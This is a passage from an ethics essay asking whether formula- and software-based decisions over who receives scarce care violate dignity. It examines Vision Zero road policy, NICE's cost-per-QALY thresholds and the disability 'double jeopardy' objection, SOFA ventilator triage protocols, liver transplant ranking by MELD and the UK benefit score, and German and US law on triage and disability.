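Using software to allocate ventilators involves two decisions at different times. When a hospital approves the program, nobody knows which patients it will refuse, so they are statistical victims, like the people who will die on the roads next year. If the program saves more people than the doctors would, the hospital can offer everyone in the city Frick's justification. Some weeks later, the program makes a decision about one identified woman, whose name, age and test results are in her medical record, and refuses her a ventilator.

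A written triage protocol works in the same way. A committee approves it without knowing who will fall ill, and a clerk later applies it to a particular patient. The distinction between statistical and identified victims therefore separates making a policy from applying it, and both people and machines can do either. On some motorways, software changes the posted speed limit minute by minute as traffic builds up. No official reviews each change, and the changes affect how many people crash, yet hardly anyone would call this an affront to the drivers' dignity. So other machines probably trouble people because they act on someone in particular.

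The deaths a speed limit allows fall on no one in particular, so the objector can narrow the dignity objection to decisions about identified people. Premise 1 would then no longer cover speed limits, and they would drop out of the consistency argument. This helps the objector, but not with the clerk, who also acts on an identified patient.

It is also hard to reconcile with Heyns's complaint about deciding in advance. Officials who set a speed limit, like the developers of an autonomous weapon, don't know who will die as a result. If not knowing the victims excuses the officials, it can't be a reason to condemn the developers. Heyns could answer that the weapon later has to select someone, and that this needs a person's judgement. But nobody exercises judgement at that point in the clerk's hospital either.

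The woman is in the same position whether the decision is made by a clerk who can see her or by a computer that represents her as a row of numbers. Her family knows who she is, the decision takes effect on her body, and anyone reconsidering it would know whose case to reopen. None of this is possible for the people a speed limit will kill next year, because no one knows who they will be.

### Vision Zero

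Other countries accept some road deaths in exchange for shorter journeys, but Sweden officially refuses to. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Claes Tingvall, who helped design the policy, and Narelle Haworth wrote in 1999 that a society may never trade life and health for other benefits. Under Vision Zero, the people who design and run the roads bear ultimate responsibility for safety. They must expect drivers to make mistakes and prevent those mistakes from being fatal.

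In practice, this means setting the speed limit by what a human body can survive. Tingvall and Haworth proposed 30 kilometres per hour where cars might hit pedestrians, 50 at junctions where one car might hit the side of another, and 70 where cars might collide head-on. Speeds of 100 or more are acceptable only on roads whose design rules out head-on and side collisions. Engineers can therefore lower the limit or rebuild the road. Sweden has rebuilt many rural roads with three lanes and a wire barrier between the two directions, so that a driver who falls asleep hits the wire instead of an oncoming lorry. Sweden's annual road deaths have fallen by more than half since 1997, although safer cars explain part of the decline.

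Critics reply that refusing to trade lives for money can itself cause deaths. The Norwegian economist Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating road deaths could be so expensive that more people would die of other causes, because less money would be left to prevent those deaths. Sweden has not fully stopped making this trade. Its transport planners still put a monetary value on preventing a death when they compare projects, and some of its motorways have limits of 110 or 120 kilometres per hour. Defenders of Vision Zero say that a goal can guide policy even if nobody ever reaches it. This seems fair, but a country that approaches the goal gradually is still deciding how many deaths to accept in the meantime.

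An objector might cite Sweden's Vision Zero to deny premise 3, arguing that ordinary speed limits were never permissible. But the case for Vision Zero is that people die under those limits, whereas the dignity objection would be that nobody considered the people who die. The Swedish remedy is a wire barrier, which involves no more individual judgement than a speed limit. Self-driving cars that never killed or seriously injured anyone would satisfy Vision Zero.

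## QALYs: putting a price on life and health

When a health service refuses to pay for a drug, the people who lose out are easier to identify than the people who will die on the roads next year, because they share a disease and many have already been diagnosed. But the officials who refuse are still making policy for a group. They never review individual patients' records, and in England they rely on a formula that compares a drug's price with the amount of healthy life it adds.

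### From a questionnaire to a refusal

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the health service in England must fund. To measure what a medicine does for patients, it usually starts with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety. A mathematical model then converts each set of answers into a single weight, as NICE (2026) explains in a consultation on the model.

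To set the weights, researchers ask members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. If someone considers ten years in constant pain as good as eight in full health, their answer gives life with that pain a weight of 0.8, so ten such years make eight QALYs. NICE long relied on answers collected in the early 1990s but has now switched to newer ones. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) says the switch could restrict access to medicines that improve life without prolonging it.

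Consider an invented heart drug. On the present treatment, patients live another eight years at a weight of 0.7, which makes 5.6 QALYs. On the new drug they would live nine years at 0.8, which makes 7.2, so the drug adds 1.6 QALYs. If it costs £80,000 more per patient than the present treatment, the cost per QALY gained is £80,000 ÷ 1.6 = £50,000. (NICE also gives less weight to costs and benefits in later years, which this example ignores.)

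NICE compares that result with a standard threshold range, now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The range was previously £20,000 to £30,000, and the heart drug is not cost-effective under either. The change took effect on 31 March 2026 and was the first since NICE began work in 1999, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees using the old range looked for a cost below the lower figure, considered other factors such as uncertainty and innovation if the cost fell between the two, and did not regard a drug as cost-effective above the upper figure.

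The range has exceptions. NICE accepts a higher cost per QALY for treatments of the most severe diseases, and £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare ones. A doctor can also ask the health service to fund a drug for one patient whose case is clinically exceptional. But a heart patient who would benefit as much as all the others isn't exceptional, so she can't get the drug this way.

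### The patients who pay for a yes

If ministers overrule the committee and pay for the drug, treating 100 heart patients costs an extra £8 million and gains them 160 QALYs in total. Unless the health budget grows, the money has to come from other care.

Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, cites research from York that spending £3 billion on prevention could produce about 618,000 QALYs, roughly three times as many as spending it on treatment. That works out to about £15,000 per QALY for ordinary treatment. At that rate, £8 million would have produced more than 500 QALYs elsewhere in the health service, over three times what the heart patients gain.

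The people who lose those 500 QALYs might include a man who waits another year for a new hip and a woman whose clinic cuts its hours, so nobody notices her high blood pressure before she has a stroke. The estimate is rough because nobody can trace which patients lose. But if it is approximately right, funding a drug that only just meets the new threshold takes more health from some patients than it gives to others.

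Refusing a drug harms identifiable patients, while cancelling other care to pay for it harms statistical ones, so Schelling's contrast applies within a single budget. The government can point to patients as young as 12 who will receive a brain cancer drug under the new range, but it can't identify who will wait longer because of the change.

### One patient's choice and another patient's loss

For Kant, whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, and QALYs seem to make people replaceable in this way. A year that one patient loses counts as fully made up for if another patient gains a year of the same quality. *Medicine in society* states the opposing view that all people are of equal value because their value is indefinable, and that it therefore makes no sense to compare some years of Mrs A's life with some years of Mr B's. Taken literally, this would forbid a doctor to prefer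 giving Mr B forty years over giving Mrs A a week, and few people would accept that.

In *QALYfying the value of life*, the British philosopher John Harris (1987) accepts QALYs for choosing between treatments for the same patient, but not for choosing between patients. If a patient prefers one healthy year to three miserable ones, her doctor should offer her the healthy year, because she gives up the longer life for her own benefit. It doesn't follow that she should die so that somebody else can have a healthy year, since she would get nothing in return.

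Harris imagines six patients who would each gain one year from an operation, and a seventh, George, who would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much. Each pound spent on George produces 1.4 times as much life, so a service that maximises QALYs puts him first. Harris thinks a society that values its citizens would save as many of them as possible, since each of them loses everything by dying.

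Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends QALYs, replies in *Against “Saving Lives”* that doctors only ever postpone death, and that some postponements are worth more than others. Harris partly agrees, since he accepts that a few more hours or days may not be worth having, though he leaves that judgement to the patient. If he admits that the length of the postponement can matter, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering at a year.

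Harris also denies that the health service has to choose as often as it claims. He argues that the state doesn't refuse anyone a fair trial because of the expense, and that health care protects something even more important than liberty. He concludes that governments should search the whole national budget, including defence, for money before they let anyone die for lack of it. This is a fair challenge to any particular health budget. But a government that funded every possible extension of life before anything else would have little left for schools, and courts do ration lawyers and hearing dates.

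Even with a larger budget, a health service would have to choose between keeping people alive and making their lives better. According to a 1986 BBC programme that Harris cites, £200,000 would produce 10 QALYs if spent on kidney dialysis, 266 if spent on hip replacements and 1,197 if spent on advice against smoking. Harris would generally put dialysis first, because its patients will otherwise die. Alan Williams, the York economist whose account of the QALY Harris was attacking, replied in the same issue of the journal that an improvement in health is equally valuable whoever receives it, and that a service should provide it unless this prevents a greater improvement for someone else.

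### Double jeopardy

Harris's best-known objection concerns people with a lasting disability. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* gives a numerical example. An illness leaves patients with a 10 per cent chance of surviving into the next period, which we can take to be a year, and a treatment makes their survival certain. Patients with no earlier disability would live that year at a weight of 0.8, and those already disabled at 0.4. Suppose the treatment costs £18,000.

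| | No earlier disability | Lasting disability |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of survival | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight of the year gained | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| QALYs gained | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Cost per QALY | £25,000 | £50,000 |

The treatment works equally well for both groups, but it meets NICE's threshold only for the first. Harris calls this double jeopardy because a woman who has already had the misfortune of becoming disabled then has her disability counted against her when she needs treatment to stay alive.

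A health service can avoid this result by using the same average weight for everyone who has the illness. That doesn't help when the illness itself causes the disability. A drug that prolongs life with muscular dystrophy can only add years with muscular dystrophy, and the public gives those years a low weight. Some states of health have weights below zero, and *The QALY is ableist* points out that prolonging a life in such a state produces negative QALYs. A drug that prolonged such a life would therefore count as harmful even if it were free.

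The weights may also be wrong. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* reports that young wheelchair users define quality of life partly by achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which the standard questionnaires don't explicitly measure. If better questions raised the weight in the example from 0.4 to 0.7, the disabled patient's gain would rise from 0.36 to 0.63 QALYs, which would narrow the gap but not close it. If life with the disability had the same weight as life without it, the gap would close, but a cure for the disability would add no QALYs.

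Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that difficulties like this show that every method of allocating health care has some objectionable result, and that removing one creates another. Some methods avoid double jeopardy. One such method, in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, counts each added year equally for everyone, so both groups in the table gain 0.90. But it also gives a drug that lets people live ten more years in bed the same score as one that lets them live ten more years on their feet.

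Defenders of QALYs deny that the disabled patient's life counts for less. According to Chappell's *The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014), the method favours larger benefits over smaller ones and doesn't penalise anyone for poor initial health. A treatment that raises someone's quality-of-life weight from 0.4 to 0.9 adds half a QALY a year, while one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds a tenth. QALYs can therefore favour disabled people. Opponents of an American ban on QALYs made the same argument, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024).

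This is right about treatments that remove a disability, but Harris's example is a man who will have paraplegia whether or not doctors save him. Chappell accepts that such patients will have lower priority and thinks this is justified because they gain less. The dispute is over whether they gain less. A year with paraplegia may be a smaller benefit than a year in full health, but the man's only alternative is death, and he may want the year as much as anyone else would.

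Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs in 1995 with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Suppose you are equally likely to be either patient in the table, and only one can have the treatment. Your expected gain is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 QALYs if the patient without a disability is treated, and 0.18 if the other is. Harris replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995) that the method remains open to his charge. Singer and his co-authors answered him again the following year in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*.

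Their argument resembles Frick's defence of the risky vaccine, but it is weaker. Ann had the same prospects as every other child before the vaccinations, but a woman born with muscular dystrophy has the prospects of a patient without it only in the imagined position behind the veil. The service that refuses her therefore can't justify its rule the way many speed limits can be justified, by showing that the rule was in each person's interest beforehand.

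### Legal limits

American law has supported Harris's position on this point. In the early 1990s Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. Its first draft list, in 1990, ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and placed dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. The state then dropped the strict formula and ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments by other methods, planning to fund the first 587. It still used a telephone survey in which residents had rated states of health.

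In 1992 the federal health department refused to approve the plan because it held that the survey reflected healthy people's assumptions about disabled lives and that using it would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the ratings and won approval the next year. Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026), an opinion piece by former members of Congress, says the government told states at the time that using QALYs would break the law. The refusal was narrower than that, since Oregon had already stopped ranking by cost per QALY. The state also continued rationing after 1993.

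Congress went further in 2010. U.S. Code's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research* forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. Officials using research that compares treatments also may not value prolonging a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life less than prolonging anyone else's. They may still compare how well different treatments prolong life, even where age or disability causes the difference. In the double jeopardy table, the law lets them consider the survival figures but not use the weights to discount them.

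A federal rule applies a similar principle to hospitals, state programmes and others that receive money from the health department. *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) bars them from denying or limiting care by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The rule does not prohibit every use of QALYs, because its wording leaves room for measuring whether a treatment relieves pain.

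That part of the rule has survived a court case over other parts. The disability organisation AAPD (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 a federal judge in *Texas v. Kennedy* struck out, for all states, the rule's requirements on caring for disabled people in the community. The judge approved a settlement that the government and several states had proposed. DREDF's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) condemns that settlement but says it leaves the rest of the 2024 rule unchanged. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend Medicare's ban to other federal programmes, but it had not become law by January 2026.

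Germany has never adopted a general threshold. When a new drug comes on the market, a national committee judges whether it is better than existing treatments for the same disease, and the public insurers then negotiate a price with the manufacturer. Officials therefore do not have to say how much a year of life is worth across all diseases. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that if a patient has a life-threatening illness with no standard treatment, public insurers must pay for an unproven one that offers some real prospect of helping. The court relied on the right to life and the state's social duties more than on dignity. Price still matters, since a manufacturer that dislikes the result of the negotiations can withdraw its drug.

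In 1997, the year it adopted Vision Zero, Sweden's parliament approved three ranked principles for setting priorities in health care. The first is human dignity, which means that everyone has equal value and the same right to care, whatever their personal characteristics or position in society. The second is need and solidarity, which means that more goes to those with the greatest needs. The third is cost-effectiveness.

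Swedish officials nonetheless ration drugs by cost. The agency that decides which drugs the state will subsidise calculates a cost per QALY, accepts a higher cost when the disease is more severe, and refuses drugs that still cost too much. It has no official threshold, but its decisions imply rough limits. The officials evidently do not think that refusing a drug because of its price denies the patients' equal worth. The dignity principle still constrains them, even if one could call their position hypocritical. It forbids them to prefer a patient because she is rich or useful, but it doesn't oblige them to pay whatever a manufacturer asks.

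### Pricing a treatment and pricing a person

The defenders' best reply to the Kantian complaint is that a threshold puts a price on treatments, not on people. If the maker of the invented heart drug cut its extra cost from £80,000 to £40,000, the cost per QALY would fall to £25,000 and the same patients would receive it, though nothing about them had changed. Similarly, the worth of English patients did not change in March 2026, when the threshold rose by £5,000 as part of a trade agreement in which the United States dropped tariffs on British medicines.

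In September 2026, NICE declined to recommend lenacapavir, a six-monthly injection that prevents HIV almost completely. *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP* (Collins, 2026) reports that the manufacturer had asked for a higher price than one based on roughly £30,000 per QALY, and that a further decision was due in November. The American list price is $28,000 a year, while makers of generic drugs have promised to supply poor countries for $40. People at risk in England can reasonably be angry about the refusal, but their complaint is about the price of the injection and the size of the budget. Paying more for it would take money from the care of other patients, who also have dignity.

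This reply doesn't work for double jeopardy. In the table, the price and the increase in the chance of survival are the same for both patients. The result differs only because one patient has a disability that the treatment isn't meant to cure. To meet the £25,000 figure for her, the manufacturer would have to halve its price to £9,000, and the discount would reflect her disability rather than the drug's effect. So if a threshold values every patient's survival equally, it prices only treatments, but if it gives less value to the survival of disabled patients, it also ranks people.

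Premise 3 of the consistency argument, that the practices are permissible, therefore needs qualifying. Health services openly refuse treatments that cost too much, even in Sweden, which puts dignity first, and the critic can rely on that practice. But the critic can't rely on disability weights that decide whose life to prolong, because many people reject them on grounds of dignity and American law restricts them. An objector can therefore condemn a machine that ranks patients in this way without condemning a practice that societies have agreed to accept.

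However, the reason for rejecting those weights has little to do with machines or a lack of deliberation. The 2024 rule also covers doctors, and according to The Hertel Report's *HHS rule strengthening protections against disability discrimination*, it bars treatment decisions based on a belief that a disabled person's life has less value. A doctor who spent an hour at a paraplegic man's bedside and then refused to save him because of his paraplegia would break the rule, even though she had considered his case individually.

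An ordinary threshold raises a different difficulty for the dignity objector. NICE's committee deliberates, hears from patients and may depart from its usual range, so an objector could deny premise 2 on the grounds that the practice contains judgement. But the committee deliberates about a drug, not about whether a particular woman with heart failure should have two more years with her grandchildren. Unless her case is clinically exceptional, nobody else in the health service has to consider that either.

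## Triage scores and transplant rankings: choosing between patients by formula

When two patients need the only free ventilator, hospital staff have to refuse one of them, and they know who that patient is. After a dangerous strain of bird flu emerged in 2005, American states began writing protocols for such shortages. Many of these protocols rank patients with a score that intensive-care doctors had devised for another purpose.

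### Scoring organ failure

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, each from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). The six grades add up to a total between 0 and 24. Most of the grades come from routine tests. For the kidneys, staff measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A level below 1.2 milligrams per decilitre scores 0, and a level of 5 or more scores 4. Doctors designed SOFA in the 1990s to describe how ill a patient was, not to choose whom to treat.

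The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law put it to that second use in its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). The task force, a panel of doctors, lawyers, clergy and ethicists, wanted to save as many lives as possible in a severe influenza pandemic. It considered only patients' chances of surviving their current illness, because predictions about later years leave more room for prejudice about whose life is worth living.

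Under the procedure, doctors first exclude patients who would die almost at once even with treatment. They then sort the others into colour groups by SOFA score. Patients with a score of 7 or less are red and get ventilators first, those with 8 to 11 are yellow and get any that remain, and those above 11 are blue and get none. (Green is for people who don't need a ventilator.) Finally, doctors reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. Patients keep their ventilator only if they are improving.

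The doctor at the bedside examines the patient and sends the test results to a triage officer or committee that assigns the colour without ever meeting the patient. Doctors therefore do not have to rule against their own patients, and having a persuasive doctor gives a patient no advantage.

The task force rejected other methods as the main basis for choosing. It thought that doctors' unaided judgement was too subjective and that a cut-off for old age would discriminate. Han and Koch (2020), who had both worked on the guidelines, explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that "first come, first served" would penalise people who have no car or who delay seeking help because they distrust hospitals.

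### Two patients and one ventilator

Suppose that Ruth, who is 68, and Daniel, who is 35, arrive on the same night and one ventilator is free.

| Organ system | What staff measure | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen supplied | 3 | 3 |
| Clotting | Platelets | 0 | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Brain | Responsiveness | 1 | 0 |
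| Kidneys | Creatinine or urine output | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **8** |

Ruth is red and Daniel is yellow, so Ruth gets the ventilator, and her age makes no difference. Daniel gets oxygen through a mask and whatever drugs might help. He will get a ventilator only if one becomes free that no red patient needs.

Daniel's kidneys score 3 because his creatinine is 3.5. If it had been 3.4, they would have scored 2, bringing his total to 7 and making him red like Ruth. The guidelines treat red patients as having equal chances of survival, so a lottery would have decided between them. A difference of 0.1, which could be a laboratory error, therefore determines whether Daniel has no chance of this ventilator or an even one. If he had also been 17, he could have won the tie without a lottery, because the task force allowed youth to break ties between children and adults.

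Ruth can still lose the ventilator. If her score has risen to 12 after two days, she moves into the blue category, and the triage officer can give her ventilator to a red patient who is waiting. If several patients on ventilators are blue, a lottery decides which of them loses theirs. But if every patient on a ventilator is red, none of them loses it, however many red patients are waiting.

Han and Koch stress that patients do not compete and that the triage officer may not compare one with another. The officer does assign the colours this way, but that is little comfort to Daniel, who would have had the ventilator if Ruth had gone to another hospital.

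The lottery is a problem for the version of the dignity objection that requires somebody to deliberate about each death. It involves the least deliberation of any step in the procedure, yet many people would consider it the most respectful way to choose between two patients with equal chances. Any further reason for preferring Ruth to Daniel, such as her job or her grandchildren, would rank them as people. An objector can reply that a person looked for a medical difference and turned to chance only after finding none. But that person was looking at two sets of test results, and the guidelines had already determined which differences counted.

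### How well SOFA predicts death

A common measure of a score's accuracy is how often a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The measure is 0.5 for a score no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score.

In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues applied this test to the SOFA scores of 675 American patients with COVID-19 pneumonia, recorded shortly before the patients went on ventilators. The result was 0.59, worse than the 0.66 for age alone. An earlier study of 154 hospital patients in Wuhan by Zou and colleagues had reported 0.87, but a score separates patients more easily when some are far sicker than others, and patients competing for a ventilator all have failing lungs.

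Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of patients, with one ventilator for each pair. In every pair, one patient would survive with the ventilator and the other would die even with it. A coin toss would save 500 people. A score with an accuracy of 0.59 would save about 590, and one with an accuracy of 0.80 would save 800. The weaker score would therefore save about 210 fewer people, and nobody could identify who they were. The New York protocol would probably save fewer than 590, since it treats a score of 2 and a score of 7 as equal.

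Some evidence suggests that a better rule was possible. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), Julien Grand-Clément and colleagues used records from the Montefiore hospitals in New York to compute short decision trees that a triage officer could follow on paper. In their simulations, these rules led to significantly fewer deaths from a shortage of ventilators than New York State's guidelines. The simulations used data from one hospital group in one pandemic, so the rules might do less well elsewhere.

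SOFA's errors may also affect some groups more than others. In 2021, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues used records from 27 hospitals and found that the score overestimated how many Black patients would die. If hospitals had set priorities by SOFA, they would have wrongly left about 9 per cent of all Black patients out of the top priority group. Leaving out creatinine, the measurement that made Daniel lose his place, reduced the problem.

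But people want more from a triage rule than accuracy. Since age predicted death better than SOFA did, a more accurate formula might well include age, and Ruth might then lose to Daniel. New York deliberately gave up whatever accuracy an age limit would have added.

The reassessment times suited influenza better than COVID-19. Han and Koch report that COVID-19 patients typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days, so a rule requiring marked improvement within five days would have taken ventilators from many patients who were going to recover. They advised against following that part of the protocol strictly. By July 2020, when they published, no American state or hospital had officially used SOFA to allocate ventilators, so critics who cite New York are citing a rule that officials had approved but not applied.

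### Ranking patients for a liver

Transplant services provide the critic with a better example, because they use formulas to rank named patients every day. In 2002 the United States began ranking adults who needed a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. The original formula was:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

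Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. "Ln" is the natural logarithm, so a rise from 1 to 2 adds as much to the score as a rise from 2 to 4. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 5.24 + 7.76 + 3.88 + 6.43 = 23.31, which rounds to 23. If her creatinine rises to 2, her score rises to 26 and she moves ahead of otherwise equally matched patients who score 24 or 25.

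MELD predicts much better than SOFA did in Raschke's study. Russell Wiesner and colleagues tested it in 2003 on 3,437 people waiting for a liver and found an accuracy of 0.83 for death within three months. But it was still unfair to women, who tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. The version in use since 2023 adds 1.33 points for women and also includes sodium and albumin measurements.

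MELD puts the sickest patients first, but a liver service could have other aims. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three aims that the National Health Service considered. The first is need, which MELD follows. The second is utility, which means choosing whoever would live longest after the transplant. The third is benefit, the difference between how long a patient would live with the liver and without it. The table shows how these aims can favour different patients, using invented figures for how many of the next five years each patient can expect to live.

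| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 30 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Ben, 63 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Clare, 55 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Clare comes first by need, Ana by utility and Ben by benefit. Since March 2018 the UK has used benefit to allocate most livers from donors who have died from brain injury. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the transplant benefit score from registry data, as they describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One statistical model estimates survival on the waiting list and another estimates survival after a transplant. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. A computer recalculates it for every patient whenever a liver becomes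 available. The statisticians took the weight given to a year of age from the data, not from a committee's decision. The score is therefore a simple learned model, and it already ranks people for treatment that may save their lives.

This method put younger patients at a disadvantage. The score counts only the next five years, so if Ana would live another forty years with a new liver, thirty-five of them are ignored. Age also raises the estimated risk of dying without a transplant, so when two patients have the same test results, the older one usually appears to gain more. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, that death rates became more equal across age groups, and that fewer people died soon after joining the list. Younger patients were already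 waiting longer before 2018.

The scheme's overall results are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Before it, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent. Survival in the year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

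Officials have adjusted the score twice, but neither change removed age. In October 2022 they updated the estimates behind it, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. A committee then reviewed the whole scheme, and a draft of its report recommended that age should no longer count as an unadjusted variable, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The charity complains that officials had still not made some earlier changes more than five years after agreeing to them. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin.

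### Who can depart from the ranking

Premise 2 of the consistency argument requires that these practices settle who lives or dies without individual judgement. As written, New York's protocol comes close to doing so. The triage officer works from a score and a colour, much like the clerk with the printed table. A patient or family can appeal before the decision takes effect, but only over a procedural or technical mistake, such as overlooking one of the criteria. Daniel could complain that the laboratory had mixed up his blood sample, but not that a cut-off of 7 was unfair to him. Reviewers would later check past decisions, which might help future patients.

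However, the guidelines are voluntary, because the task force wanted hospitals to be able to adapt them as they learned about a new disease. The task force also advised that treatment decisions "should be made on an individual (patient) basis", considering all relevant clinical factors. An objector could cite this advice as evidence that judgement remains, although in the same document the task force rejects doctors' judgement as the main way to choose. A triage officer who moved Daniel ahead of Ruth because he seemed likely to survive would be doing what the protocol was meant to prevent. New York had not used the protocol, so there is no record of how often triage officers would depart from it.

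Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a surgeon who is offered a liver for a named patient has 45 minutes to accept or decline it. She considers both the donor and the patient, and may reasonably decline a fatty liver for a frail man who can wait for a better one. Records show that surgeons often decline. In the scheme's first ninety months, excluding a period during the pandemic, about 4,400 livers reached the stage at which the benefit score ranks patients, and surgeons transplanted only 2,389 of them into the patients the scheme named. The median liver had two named offers, and one patient received 34 offers.

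The surgeon can decline the liver for Ben, but she cannot then choose to give it to Ana, even if Ana is in the next bed. The computer's list determines who receives the next offer. Surgeons can choose any patient on their own list only if named offers have ended or the liver comes from a different kind of donor.

This veto differs from the abort button on a weapon, which Heyns's more generous standard would accept as human control. Someone who presses the button spares the person whom the machine has selected to die. A surgeon who declines a liver takes treatment away from the person whom the computer has selected to receive it. She can do nothing for a patient who ranks too low to get an offer, and that patient is the one with a complaint. So although the scheme contains a great deal of human judgement, very little of it concerns the people who lose. (Whether refusing someone a liver is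 morally comparable to killing is a separate question.)

In some countries, a panel of doctors can review a patient's score. An American transplant team that thinks MELD understates a patient's urgency can ask a national board for a higher score, according to UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. Liver cancer is the standard example, because a tumour can become untreatable while the patient's blood tests still look fairly good.

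Britain has an appeals panel too, but it decides whether patients may join the waiting list, not where they rank on it. The panel approved 128 of 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, according to *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Representatives of the seven transplant centres vote on each case, except that the centre that submitted the appeal may not take part. A patient whose appeal succeeds joins the list on the ordinary terms. The draft review recommended an appeals process for ranking as well, which suggests that patients lacked an adequate one.

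Doctors also still choose some recipients themselves. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes first to the nearest transplant centre, whose doctors decide who receives it. These livers made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first ninety months, or about a quarter. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline, because doctors have used it to help patients whom the benefit score ranks too low. During the first wave of COVID-19, officials suspended named offers for more than three months and let centres give livers to any patient in urgent need.

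The charity still wants a score, though, but a simpler one that patients can see and calculate, with an appeal for those whom it fits badly. PSC Support's *NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks for independent experts to review the algorithm and reconsider how much age counts. Patients report great anxiety because they can't understand or question their priority. That is close to the dignity objection that nobody considers the individual. But a printed table would leave them in the same position if they couldn't appeal, and an appeal might change that even if a computer calculated the score.

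Premise 2 is therefore true of the ranking but not of the whole allocation process. British doctors decide who joins the list, whether each liver suits the patient, and who receives the livers that the formula doesn't cover. But Ana may die because she ranked below Ben for every suitable liver, and nobody had to consider whether the ranking was right in her case.

### Germany's triage law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the country's triage statute in 2025, but it did not base its decision on the protection of individual judgement.

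The law began with a complaint by severely disabled people, who feared that doctors would refuse them intensive care during the pandemic. In December 2021 the court ruled in their favour, holding that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging anyone because of disability required parliament to protect disabled people when intensive care ran short. The court had heard evidence that doctors might unintentionally underestimate a disabled patient's chances, so leaving the decision entirely to the doctor at the bedside was part of the danger.

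Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) sets out its terms. When an infectious disease contributed to a shortage, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

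The German statute shared New York's aim but left the decision to two doctors who both had to see the patients, whereas New York's triage officer never meets them. The statute also forbade doctors to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, so Ruth would have kept hers even if her score had risen to 12.

Intensive-care and emergency doctors challenged the law, arguing that it interfered with their own freedom of conscience and freedom to practise their profession. On 23 September 2025 the court rejected the conscience complaint because the doctors had described their work in general and not specific treatment decisions, but it upheld the complaint about occupational freedom. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the operative wording published in the official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, declares section 5c void and incompatible with Article 12(1) of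 the constitution, which protects that freedom.

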